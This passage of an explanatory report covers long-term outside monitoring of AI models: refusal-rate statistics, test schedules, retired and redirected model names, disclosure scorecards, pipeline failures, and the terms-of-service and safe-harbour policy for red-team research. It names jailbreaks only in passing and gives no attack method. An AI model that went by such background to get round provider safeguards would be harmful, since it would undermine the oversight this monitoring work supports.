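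The same arithmetic applies to AI Watchman's abortion category. If GPT-5 always refuses two of the ten pages and never refuses the other eight, 100 repeats of each page will produce 1,000 answers and a refusal rate of exactly 20%. That rate still has a standard error of about 13 points as an estimate for abortion pages in general, because it rests on ten pages. Repeats can establish that the model now refuses those two pages, but the researchers would need more pages to learn whether it has become more cautious about abortion.

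Zhou and colleagues also work out the best number of repeats when new questions cost money to write and check. If a new question costs $c_p$ and one answer costs $c_g$, it is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\, c_p}{\sigma_b^2\, c_g}}$$

where $\mu_w$ is the variance between runs of one question and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between questions. On their benchmark, a question that cost 100 times as much as an answer would justify about five runs. They had a single round of testing in mind. A series pays for a question once and for answers in every wave, so over a year of fortnightly waves the same formula gives about one run. That favours AI Watchman's design of many pages with one attempt each, at least for tracking broad topics.

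### False alarms across hundreds of topics

Testing more topics also produces more false alarms. At a 5% risk of a false alarm per topic, AI Watchman's 421 topics would produce about 21 false alarms per wave for each model, even if the model never changed. Over a year of fortnightly waves, each model would have more than 500.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of topics, which keeps the risk of any false alarm in a wave at or below 5%. The threshold for each topic is then about 0.01%. With ten pages per topic and one attempt at each, a standard test at that threshold would not detect a rise from no refusals to eight out of ten. The remedy would therefore remove nearly all the real discoveries along with the false alarms.

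The group would spend its money better by using the routine wave as a screen and retesting only the topics that stand out. Twenty attempts at each of ten pages in 21 topics come to 4,200 prompts, a little more than one ordinary wave. Twenty attempts at every page would take more than 62,000. If the retest also has a 5% risk of error, about one of the 21 false alarms would still appear to be real. The group has to use fresh answers, since the original ones made the topic stand out, and it has to act quickly, because a seven-day episode may be over before the retest begins.

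### When a fixed schedule is not the best choice

A sparse schedule is enough when only lasting changes matter and nobody needs to date them precisely. Six attempts per page every quarter will measure such a change with less noise than one attempt every fortnight. Groups can also vary the schedule by model. By August 2026, Cummins-Mburu and colleagues were running the cheaper models daily and the expensive ones weekly or "bi-weekly" to save money. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose fall in July had shown the value of daily tests, was in the group tested least often.

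Event-triggered waves work well when a group knows in advance when a change is likely, for example around an election or a product launch. One wave the day before and another the day after can date a change to within two days. But silent updates come without warning, and a group that had waited for OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 would have started testing after GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fell. Testing only around news events also gives the group no data from quiet weeks, so it can't tell whether refusals change just as much when nothing is happening.

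Random timing helps if a model's behaviour follows a cycle. GardenBench runs at 2 a.m. every day, so it would miss a problem that occurs only in the afternoon. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked one dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for nearly three months. They found no long-term trend but report daily and weekly cycles that explain 20% of the variation and move the average score by up to 14% of the scale. They suspect that providers lower quality when their servers are busy, and advise researchers to spread their tests evenly over whole weeks.

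The researchers' evidence for the cycles is weak. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would vary by about 0.082 through chance alone, and the published figures imply that they varied by about 0.083. The researchers also checked nearly 90 frequencies at a 5% threshold each and found six peaks, when chance would produce about four.

Still, varying the time of a test is a sensible precaution, and it need only slightly reduce the chance of catching a short episode. Evenly spaced fortnightly waves have a 50% chance of catching a seven-day episode. If the group instead picks one random time within each fortnight, the chance is 48%. Completely random dates, averaging one wave a fortnight, would lower it to 39%, because some waves would bunch together and leave long intervals elsewhere.

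## Why is past behaviour hard to reconstruct?

A monitoring group has to choose its questions in advance, so it will have no stored answers on a topic that becomes important later. Its best hope is that the old system is still running and can be tested on the new topic. Chen and colleagues were lucky in 2023 because OpenAI still offered the March version of GPT-4 alongside the June one.

Outsiders often can't reconstruct a model's past behaviour. The provider may have withdrawn the old version or put a different model behind the same name. Even if the old version is still available, its system prompt and filters may have changed without any public record. The web pages it used to read may also have changed, and outsiders can't know what it had stored about each user.

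### Retired versions

In April 2025 the developers of Aider, an open-source programming assistant, reported that running their benchmark on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 had cost $6.32. The figure was wrong because litellm, a software package that connects Aider to models, had left reasoning tokens out of its counts, according to Aider's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 benchmark cost* (2025). A model generates these tokens while working towards an answer, and customers pay for them.

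The developers had recorded which build of their software they used, so they could reconstruct their side of the test. They reran that build, ruled out a wrong price as the cause, and tried different versions of litellm until they found the one that fixed the counts. But they couldn't repeat the original measurement, because Google no longer offered the model. The next version cost about $37 on the same benchmark. That is a poor estimate of the missing cost, since developers on Google's forum complained that the new version used many more reasoning tokens.

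Aider adopted the repaired litellm on April 28, and Google replaced the model on May 6. A rerun in those eight days would have produced the right figure, but apparently nobody had noticed the mistake yet. In *8th May 2025*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes a similar counting error in a plugin for Gemini. Google's API reports reasoning tokens and answer tokens separately, so anyone who had saved both numbers could add them up later. Willison corrected the costs in earlier posts, typically from about 12.3 to 16.3 cents. Aider couldn't make the same correction because it had only litellm's incomplete counts.

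Companies retire models largely because of the cost of keeping them running. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Anthropic acknowledges that retirement restricts research on past models.

Some models last much longer than others. Google Cloud lists gemini-1.5-pro-001 as released on May 24, 2024 and retired exactly a year later. Google's Gemini API changelog shows that gemini-3.7-flash came out on August 13, 2026 and was gone by October 8, eight weeks later. Notice periods also vary. Google announced the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash 103 days ahead, but gave only 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in early 2026. A group like AI Watchman, whose rounds take about ten days, would have had to start its last round almost immediately to finish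 before the shutdown.

A provider can also close a model to new customers before closing it to everyone. On September 18, 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had actively used them before. It said that the models were not deprecated and that it would serve them until further notice. On November 2, it announced that from December 1 it would redirect requests for two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, to newer models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements. A research group that had never used Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore not have started testing it in October.

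### Names that now point elsewhere

When Google withdrew the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, programs could go on using its name. Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, announced for Google on May 6 that the name now pointed to the new version, "so no action is required to use the improved model". The changelog makes it possible to work out what was behind the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 on any date that year:

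| Dates in 2025 | Model that answered |
|---|---|
| April 4 to May 5 | The March version |
| May 6 to June 25 | gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 |
| June 26 to December 1 | gemini-2.5-pro |
| From December 2 (announced shutdown date) | None |

A group that sent its questions to this name from April to November would have combined answers from three models in one series.

The redirect led to a long argument on Google's developer forum. The opening post of *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* accepts that preview models can change without notice, but argues that a date in a model's name means a fixed snapshot, as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic. Others replied that Google had never promised stability for previews. Either way, researchers can't assume that a dated name refers to a fixed snapshot unless the provider says so.

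One developer in the thread posted the data returned with an answer. The program had requested the March version, but the response gave its model version as 05-06. A monitoring group that saved this field with every answer could have split its series at the right place, but the requested name alone would not have shown the change. Another developer would have preferred the old name to stop working, because a failed request is obvious at once. A failed request would also be easier to notice in a monitoring series, because it leaves a gap that a redirect would fill with another model's answers.

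In June, Google redirected requests for the May version too. It had announced the change three weeks ahead, but not everyone saw the announcement. In the forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer who had noticed worse answers asked whether Google had silently replaced the model. The reply confirmed that requests now went to gemini-2.5-pro.

By late 2026 Google was redirecting the names of full releases as well as previews. Since October 8, requests for gemini-3.7-flash have gone to gemini-3.8-flash. Since December 1, requests for gemini-2.5-pro have also gone to gemini-3.8-flash, which belongs to a different product line. Google plans to redirect gemini-4-argon on December 15, nine weeks after its release.

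Other companies also redirect model names to different models. In January 2026, Together AI redirected customers using Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a model from a different family with about twice as many parameters. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes a similar policy at Groq, another hosting company, for older versions of Meta's Llama models. It also traces the history of deepseek-chat, a name that DeepSeek has kept in service since May 2024. Ten documented releases ran under that name in 19 months, so a year-long series of tests would have covered about six of them. AI Watchman uses this name for its DeepSeek tests. Dai and colleagues noted that it pointed to DeepSeek-V3-0324 in the summer of 2025, so later readers can tell which version the results apply to.

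An alias can have the same name as the version it points to. In a Google Cloud table, the alias gemini-2.0-flash points to gemini-2.0-flash-001, but the alias gemini-2.5-pro points to a version also called gemini-2.5-pro. Someone who finds "gemini-2.5-pro" in an old data file can't tell from the name whether the researchers requested that fixed version or whichever version was current.

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that affects its behaviour and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and a date. The redirects described here were not silent updates, because the companies published them. Disclosure lets researchers see where to split a series, but they still can't ask the old model new questions.

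### The software, the web and the user

Even if the right snapshot is still available, a researcher would also need the software that surrounded it to reproduce what people saw in a chat app. Seven of the companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied run both a chatbot and an API, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is using. A label such as "GPT-5" could refer to several snapshots. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. No company reports in its API responses how it routed a request.

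Eight of the nine developers in the study keep a changelog, but mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, and two flag changes relevant to safety. A researcher probably can't learn from public documents which filters ChatGPT was using on a particular day last year.

Hosting companies can change how a model behaves. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same GPT-5 model can refuse a request on one service and answer it on the other. Hosts may also store a model's weights with fewer digits (quantization), which saves memory but can change some answers. Together AI states that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4. Groq serves the same model but does not disclose its format, so nobody outside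 the company can be sure of setting up an equivalent copy.

If the system searched the web, its answer also depended on what it found that day. AI Watchman avoids this problem by using fixed Wikipedia revisions, but it can do so only because the researchers choose the text. When a chatbot chooses its own sources, a researcher needs to know which pages the search returned, in what order, and which passages went to the model. An archive may hold a copy of a news article from the right week, but it won't show whether the model received it. The only reliable solution is to save the retrieved text along with the answer, but not every chat app displays that text.

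Memory features create a different problem, because there may be no single past answer to recover. Metaxa and Engler note that these features can store a user's name, job and location, a preference for short answers, earlier chats and files from the user's computer. Two people could ask the same question on the same evening and get different answers for reasons neither could see. To reconstruct both answers, a researcher would need both people's stored data as it stood that evening. A study of how chatbots affected an election would need this for thousands of people, which is realistic only if the users or the provider saved the conversations at the time.

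### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall designed their Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how much of this information companies disclose. Its 29 questions for model developers cover subjects such as version names, changelogs, safety reports and model retirement. Another four questions are for hosting companies. The developers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The hosts were AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

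One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, date and quotation for every score. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so it's unclear how closely a second rater would have agreed.

The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta had the fewest, with 8. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, which limited what the rater could check. The average itself is a little rough. Cohere and AI21 could earn only 35 points because they had no comparable chatbot, and averaging each company's own percentage gives 45.0%. More importantly, the total treats a machine-readable changelog as worth the same as proof of which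 model a company is serving. The answers to particular questions are more useful:

| What the company does | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Uses model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a way to request a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

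The last two rows concern what Abraham and Bucknall call the chain of custody, an unbroken link between the model in a safety report and the one customers use. GPT-5 is their main example. OpenAI published a detailed safety report with results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report does not specify which snapshot produced the results. If a researcher in 2028 found that this snapshot refused more often than reported, the model could have changed after the evaluation, or the report could have described a different snapshot.

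Anthropic is the only company that identifies which model snapshot it evaluated. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version. But some of the report's results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards, so they do not describe the released model alone.

The zero in the last row depends on how strictly one reads the question. Under the scoring guide, an outsider must be able to use public information to connect the model in the API to a particular safety evaluation, and Claude Opus 4.7 arguably passes that test. In their discussion, Abraham and Bucknall also ask for a way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the API match those in the evaluation, which no company in the study offers. A model name in an API response is only the provider's own statement,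 and a customer cannot independently confirm it.

The Scorecard measures what companies publish, so a low score is not evidence that a company changes its models often or hides what it does. It also can't show how many silent updates took place, because they leave no trace in the documents. Still, missing documents make past behaviour harder to reconstruct, even if the company did nothing wrong.

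### What can still be recovered

Saved conversations are the most direct evidence of past behaviour because they contain what the whole system produced at the time, including the effects of layers that nobody recorded. Researchers can also analyse them in ways the people who saved them did not plan. For example, anyone who kept DeepSeek's replies about Taiwan from April 2025 can still count how often it replaced the requested text with a political statement, even if the original study counted only refusals. But Metaxa and Engler describe the existing collections as isolated and limited in time. The collections contain the questions users happened to ask, so they rarely include the same question at regular intervals. If two saved answers differ, the cause could be the model, the memory stored about the user or the wording of the question.

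Recorded outputs can also help identify an old model. In 2025 OpenAI offered an older moderation filter under the undated name text-moderation-latest. Dai and colleagues had the filter's recorded outputs from an earlier study. They sent the same inputs again, got matching outputs, and labelled the filter "July 2024". The method suits a filter better than a chatbot, because the filter returns numerical scores for categories such as violence and self-harm, while a chatbot's wording varies between runs.

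The match is good evidence that the filter worked the same way in July 2024 and in the summer of 2025. However, OpenAI could have introduced that version before July 2024, and the match can't rule out a temporary change between the two dates. Still, it gave the researchers a rare chance to test a 2024 system with new inputs a year later. To do this, they needed stored outputs from the earlier date and an old model that was still running, both of which are usually missing.

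A model with open weights is less likely to be lost, because anyone with a copy can run it after the hosts have dropped it. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 has open weights, so even after Together AI's redirect, a researcher can download it, ask it new questions, and learn how the original weights respond. Together AI's customers may not have received the same answers in 2025, because the host's number format, software and default settings may have differed. A few stored answers from the time would help to check this.

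Retired models sometimes stay available from another company for a while. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10, 143 days longer. Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 in September 2025, and Bedrock's end date for it was 338 days later. A group that had missed its last wave could have run the model on Bedrock during that time, though Bedrock's own settings might have affected the answers. Both Bedrock end dates have now passed.

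The same thing may have happened to the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* reported that it was still reachable through Vertex, Google's service for businesses, weeks after the redirect on the Gemini API. If so, Aider's developers might still have been able to measure the true cost there, and one name referred to two different models at the same company.

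In Abraham and Bucknall's sample, Replicate has the best system for identifying versions. It labels each version with a content hash, a string of characters computed from a file's contents that changes if even one number in the file changes. Customers can still send requests to old versions by hash, so a researcher who recorded a hash could return to that version later. But a customer who sees only the answers still has to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash, so Abraham and Bucknall go slightly too far when they conclude that the customer can verify that nothing has changed. And if the file contains only code that forwards requests to another company's API, that company can change the model without changing the hash.

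Archived documents show what a company said about a model, which is often enough to divide a series correctly. The history of gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 comes entirely from Google's changelog. When a current page wasn't enough, Abraham and Bucknall looked at Internet Archive copies from one, three, six and 12 months before they scored it. These copies would miss a policy that a company introduced and withdrew between two of those dates. Archived documents also don't include the model's answers. A changelog can show that a different model answered from May 6, but not how the earlier one would have handled a question about abortion or Israel.

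### Why preserved weights do not restore the system

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists, so it may be possible to run them again. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the promise ends with the company and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. Google's changelog lists shutdown dates and replacements for retired models but has no information on what happens to their weights.

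Anthropic's promise does not give outside researchers a right to use the models. The company made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose it in the Claude app, and others can apply for API access. Anthropic has not committed to doing this for every model. It will also keep a report on each retired model, including staff interviews with the model about its development and use, but these interviews can't replace answers to the questions in a monitoring series.

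Even full access to a model's weights provides only one part of the system that a user dealt with. Suppose that in 2028 a historian wants to know how the Claude app answered a voter's question in October 2026, and Anthropic agrees to run the preserved model. The historian would also need that week's system prompt and filters, the search results the model received, and whatever the app had stored about the voter. Anthropic may have kept some of these, but its public commitment does not mention them. Running the model on newer software or hardware could also change some answers through small rounding differences. Even if the historian obtained everything, the model would still produce a range of answers, so the historian could estimate how likely each one was but could not recover the one the voter read.

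Weights are much more useful for reconstructing a series that went through an API with no system prompt, search or memory, because there were fewer layers around the model to lose and the researchers already have their own prompts and settings. Claude Opus 3 would be a good model to test this on. A group that kept its API answers from 2024 could send the same prompts again and compare the results, as Dai and colleagues did with the moderation filter. If the new answers matched the old ones as closely as repeated runs in 2024 matched each other, the group could reasonably use new answers from Opus 3 to estimate what the API would have returned in 2024. The same test in the Claude app would be harder to interpret, because the app around the model has had two more years of updates.

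## Which technical and contractual events interrupt a series?

A series can lose data even while the provider still offers the model. The monitoring group's software may fail, or the provider may reject the group's requests or close its account. Some failures produce an error message within seconds, but others leave a record that looks complete until someone tries to use it.

Dai and colleagues describe how AI Watchman queries chat models every two weeks using cron, a standard server program that launches other programs at set times. The GPT requests go through OpenAI's Batch API, which takes many prompts at once and returns the answers later. The DeepSeek requests run between 16:30 and 00:30 UTC, the hours when DeepSeek charged less in 2025. The software then searches the answers for refusals and rebuilds the charts on the public website.

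### Runs that never start or stop halfway

Cron launches a program but doesn't check that it did its job. If the whole server is down, nothing on it can send a warning, which is how the group in the invented chart could lose three weeks. AI Watchman's website might not reveal such a failure either, because the job that collects the answers also updates the charts, which would probably stay unchanged after a failed run. A missed-run alert should therefore run on a different machine and go off when results have not arrived by a deadline.

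The deadline has to be short because each round takes ten days and a new one starts every 14 days. If someone notices within four days that a round never started, the group can still finish it before the next one is due. If no one notices for a week, the group would have to drop some pages or delay the next round.

Each request also needs a valid key, which identifies the customer's account, and an account in good standing. If the key expires, the provider rejects every request, which is obvious in the log. Running out of money partway through is easier to miss. A pass through GPT-5 cost $150 to $210 in 2025, so an account holding $100 would run out between about half and two-thirds of the way through. Whole topics would be missing if the program sent its pages topic by topic, whereas random order would spread the loss across all topics. A low-balance alert helps, as does checking that the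 number of answers matches the number of prompts.

Long rounds can make a sudden change look gradual, even when nothing breaks. Suppose that on day five of a round, a model starts refusing two of the ten pages on a topic, after it has already processed one of them. That round will show a refusal rate of 10% and the next will show 20%. Storing the time of each answer, instead of only the batch's finishing date, would reveal what happened.

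### Rate limits, outages and retries

Providers limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time and reject the excess with error code 429. Chauvin and colleagues ran into these limits when they sent one short prompt to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter. They got a correct response from 710. Many of the 103 failures were rate limits, especially on free models, and the number varied between attempts. A group that tried each endpoint only once would have wrongly excluded some that were only temporarily rate-limited.

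The usual remedy is to retry automatically and double the wait each time, which also helps with short outages. But retries need a time limit. In an hourly series, waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes add up to 31 minutes, and a sixth wait of 32 minutes would run into the next measurement. Once the limit has passed, recording a failure is better than storing a late answer under the wrong hour.

A retry program can also erase refusals. GPT-5 and DeepSeek return some refusals as error code 400, and DeepSeek labels them as invalid requests even when the request is correctly written. If a model refuses a page in this way 75% of the time and the program tries up to five times to get an answer, it will get one in 76% of waves, and the recorded refusal rate will be 24%. The program should retry only errors that signal a busy or broken service, and it should save every attempt.

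For longer outages, the group needs another way to reach the model, such as a second host. The same model can behave differently on another host, so this is only a partial substitute. Sending a few prompts by both routes in weeks without an outage would show how much the answers differ before the group has to depend on the backup.

### The 16-token rule

Providers can also change which requests they accept. To monitor endpoints cheaply, Chauvin and colleagues requested a single output token and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on September 24, 2025, these requests to the GPT-4.1 models began to fail on OpenRouter, with an error message giving a new minimum of 16 output tokens. OpenAI's own API still accepted one-token requests, so a second access route would have let the series continue unchanged.

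This failure was easy to notice because every request failed with a message that explained why. It was also cheap to fix. A program can request 16 tokens and read only the probabilities for the first, which would raise the cost of hourly requests from $0.14 to about $1.72 a year at the prices the researchers used for GPT-4.1. A group whose tests already produced long answers would not have been affected.

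A changed setting is more dangerous if the provider still returns an answer. The election study's 128-token limit, for example, cut answers short without producing an error. Tracking the share of answers that reach the limit would reveal such a problem within a wave.

### Damage that appears later

Scoring can also fail unnoticed. Dai and colleagues compiled AI Watchman's refusal phrases from each model's first wave, so the lists caught every refusal in that wave but may miss some in the tenth. The published list for GPT-4.1 contains "I can't repeat" twice, presumably once for each style of apostrophe, which suggests that even a different apostrophe could leave a refusal uncounted.

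To guard against this, someone can read a random sample of the answers that the software counted as normal. If 1% of those answers are missed refusals, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Counting the missed refusals would nearly double GPT-5's measured refusal rate of 1.2%.

A group can fix scoring mistakes later if it has kept the raw answers. AI Watchman's median page is about 19,000 characters, so a full wave for one model is roughly 60 million characters, which fits easily on any laptop. For each answer, the group also needs to record the exact prompt and settings, the host, the model name requested and the one returned, the time, any error message and the version of its own software. Aider's wrong cost figure for Gemini shows why keeping only a total is not enough.

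Lost files may go unnoticed for years, until someone wants to reanalyse an old wave. A copy stored elsewhere protects against such losses if someone occasionally checks that it opens. The record should also show when no data came in. Chauvin and colleagues shade those periods grey in their chart of detected changes, so readers can't mistake them for stability. Their 189 endpoints were tracked for a combined 42.8 years, or about 83 days each, although the project ran for more than four months. Some of the shortfall probably comes from endpoints that opened late or closed early.

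### Access that depends on permission

Technical safeguards are of little use if a provider closes the account. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers they studied restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Only Cohere does so explicitly, by forbidding use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could extend to benchmarking. Six is a generous count, since a university measuring how often a model refuses requests is not building a competing product. The hosting company Together AI also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking", so switching to a backup host can introduce a new restriction.

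In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API. Abraham and Bucknall cite this as a sign that companies can use competing-product clauses against benchmarking, but the two companies gave different accounts of what happened. Anthropic said that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms by using its programming tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that it had used the API for industry-standard benchmarking and safety improvements, according to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* adds that Anthropic promised to keep allowing access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". The episode is weak evidence that Anthropic would cut off an academic monitoring project, but it shows that a provider can decide for itself whether a use counts as benchmarking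 or competition, and revoke access while the customer still disagrees.

Companies have understandable reasons for such terms. They don't want rivals to copy their products, and they ban jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to deter people who intend harm. A provider often can't tell from the prompts alone whether the sender is a criminal or a researcher.

Researchers object that the same rules discourage legitimate testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images plagiarised existing work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and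 email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process at only three of seven companies.

They also describe colleagues who delayed work or chose less sensitive topics for fear of losing access. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who already do this research, so it can't show how common the problem is. It also excludes anyone the rules deterred completely.

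The risk that a provider will suspend a monitoring project's account depends on the questions the project asks. AI Watchman asks models to repeat encyclopaedia pages, which is unlikely to look like abuse. A project that sends the same jailbreaks every week is at greater risk. Suspension would also harm it more than a one-off audit, because it would miss every later wave until it regained access, while an auditor suspended after the test would still have the results.

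### What a safe harbour would change

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises to people who test their systems in good faith. With a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, or Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research. With a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, offer an open appeals process and restore accounts suspended by mistake. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse.

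In return, researchers would have to stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users or touching their data, and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved that power for themselves at the time.

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a narrower protection for benchmarking. They suggest it could require researchers to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period.

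Some of these conditions suit a single discovery better than a continuous record. A 90-day delay is incompatible with a public chart that updates every week, although a refused Wikipedia page would probably not count as a flaw that has to be kept secret. Notifying the provider before the tests would be a bigger problem because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, a provider could identify monitoring requests and keep its answers to them consistent while changing the model for everyone else.

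The proposal includes a technical safe harbour because a legal one alone would not prevent suspensions. Even with both, a series would have a gap if an appeal took three weeks. A company's promise also cannot protect researchers from criminal charges, for example in places where it is illegal to generate certain images even as a test. Neither safe harbour would raise a rate limit or keep an old model running.

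### Who has adopted one

The steps companies have taken are voluntary and partial. After reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security research to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that few companies offered concrete protection, even though more than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter asking for it.

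On January 20, 2026, HackerOne, a platform through which companies invite outsiders to look for security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour that its customers can adopt, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research and exempts that research from conflicting terms of service, but does not promise to restore suspended accounts. The statement covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a shop whose chatbot runs on another firm's model can't give permission on that firm's behalf. It also applies only to research reported while the company's programme is active, which may be a shorter time than a series needs. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no AI developer that had signed up, and described OpenAI and Anthropic as keeping tighter control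 over outside research.

US authorities have offered researchers some legal relief. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that this "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI research from Section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, although some common testing techniques may not violate that section. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a proposal that would protect developers instead of testers, by shielding AI companies from some legal risk if an independent body certifies them.

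In August 2026 Metaxa and Engler were still calling on legislators to create legal safe harbours for monitoring. They expect that some AI companies may sue researchers, as social media companies have done, and want universities to be ready to defend the researchers. Under HackerOne's statement, researchers should contact the company before doing anything the policy does not clearly cover. A monitoring group would do best to ask before its first wave, when a refusal would not yet break a series.

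## Who runs and pays for monitoring, and why do series end?

A group with permission to test a model still has to pay for every round of tests. DailyBench, a 2025 project by Jacob Phillips, ran a set of standard benchmarks on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues. At that rate, the whole series cost about $200 and a full year would have cost $1,825, which is a lot for one person to spend on a side project, though little for a research grant.

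The people who run such tests depend on different sources of money:

| Who runs the tests | Who pays, and for how long | Who can stop them | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | The volunteers, from month to month | The volunteers | Usually none |
| University groups | Research funders, typically for a few years | The funder, or the researchers when they move on | A new finding helps a career more than another uneventful year of data |
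| Non-profit and commercial trackers | Donors or customers, while they stay interested | The organisation or its main funders | Some sell services to the companies they rate |
| Model developers | The company, while the tests are useful to it | The company | It tests its own product and decides what to publish |
| Public bodies | Taxpayers, often through yearly budgets | Legislatures and governments | Governments also buy and promote AI |

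### What a year of testing costs

AI Watchman's 3,121 Wikipedia pages make a convenient example. Suppose that each page is 4,750 tokens long, which is roughly 19,000 characters, and that the model repeats every page in full. At $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, one pass costs, in dollars,

$$3{,}121 \times 4{,}750 \times \frac{3 + 12}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 222$$

Attempting every page 20 times in each of 26 fortnightly waves would cost about $116,000 a year for one model. At the prices Dai and colleagues paid in 2025, the same schedule would cost less, about $29,000 a year for GPT-4.1 and between $78,000 and $109,000 for GPT-5. These figures exclude wages for the people who maintain the software and check the results.

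Few groups could afford the full schedule for several models, so they have to cut something:

| Change to the full schedule | Yearly cost for one model | What the series loses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $116,000 | Nothing |
| One attempt per page | $5,800 | A reliable way to tell chance refusals from real changes |
| One wave per quarter | $17,800 | Most short episodes |
| One page for each of the 421 topics | $15,600 | Most changes that affect only a few pages on a topic |
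| Answers cut off after 200 tokens | $27,000 | Any change that appears later in an answer |

A group that kept only one abortion page, chosen at random, would have had about a 20% chance of keeping one of the two pages that accounted for GPT-5's rise in refusals. Limiting the length of answers saves money because output makes up 80% of the bill. Most refusals probably come in the first 200 tokens, but if answers were cut off there, a model that would have stopped halfway through a page would look as if it had complied.

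The timing of a cut also matters. If a group runs short of money in the second year and shortens the answers then, later results are no longer comparable with earlier ones. Choosing shorter answers before the first wave avoids this, although the whole series then has the same limitation. Dropping a model saves the most money but ends that model's series.

Chauvin and colleagues designed their one-token test to avoid such bills. At the same token prices, hourly sampling of one endpoint would cost $146 or $332 a year with the two older methods they compared, and $0.14 with theirs. For 189 endpoints, that comes to about $27,600, $62,700 and $26. But their test can show only that something has changed, not whether a model now refuses more questions about abortion, so it doesn't replace a series like AI Watchman's.

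### Volunteers and university projects

A volunteer can start a series without funding. LLM Weather's *About & Methodology* describes a small tracker that tests models six times a day on GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs for software projects. It saves the results in its code repository. A volunteer running such a tracker has little reason to favour any company, but the series may depend on one person's free time.

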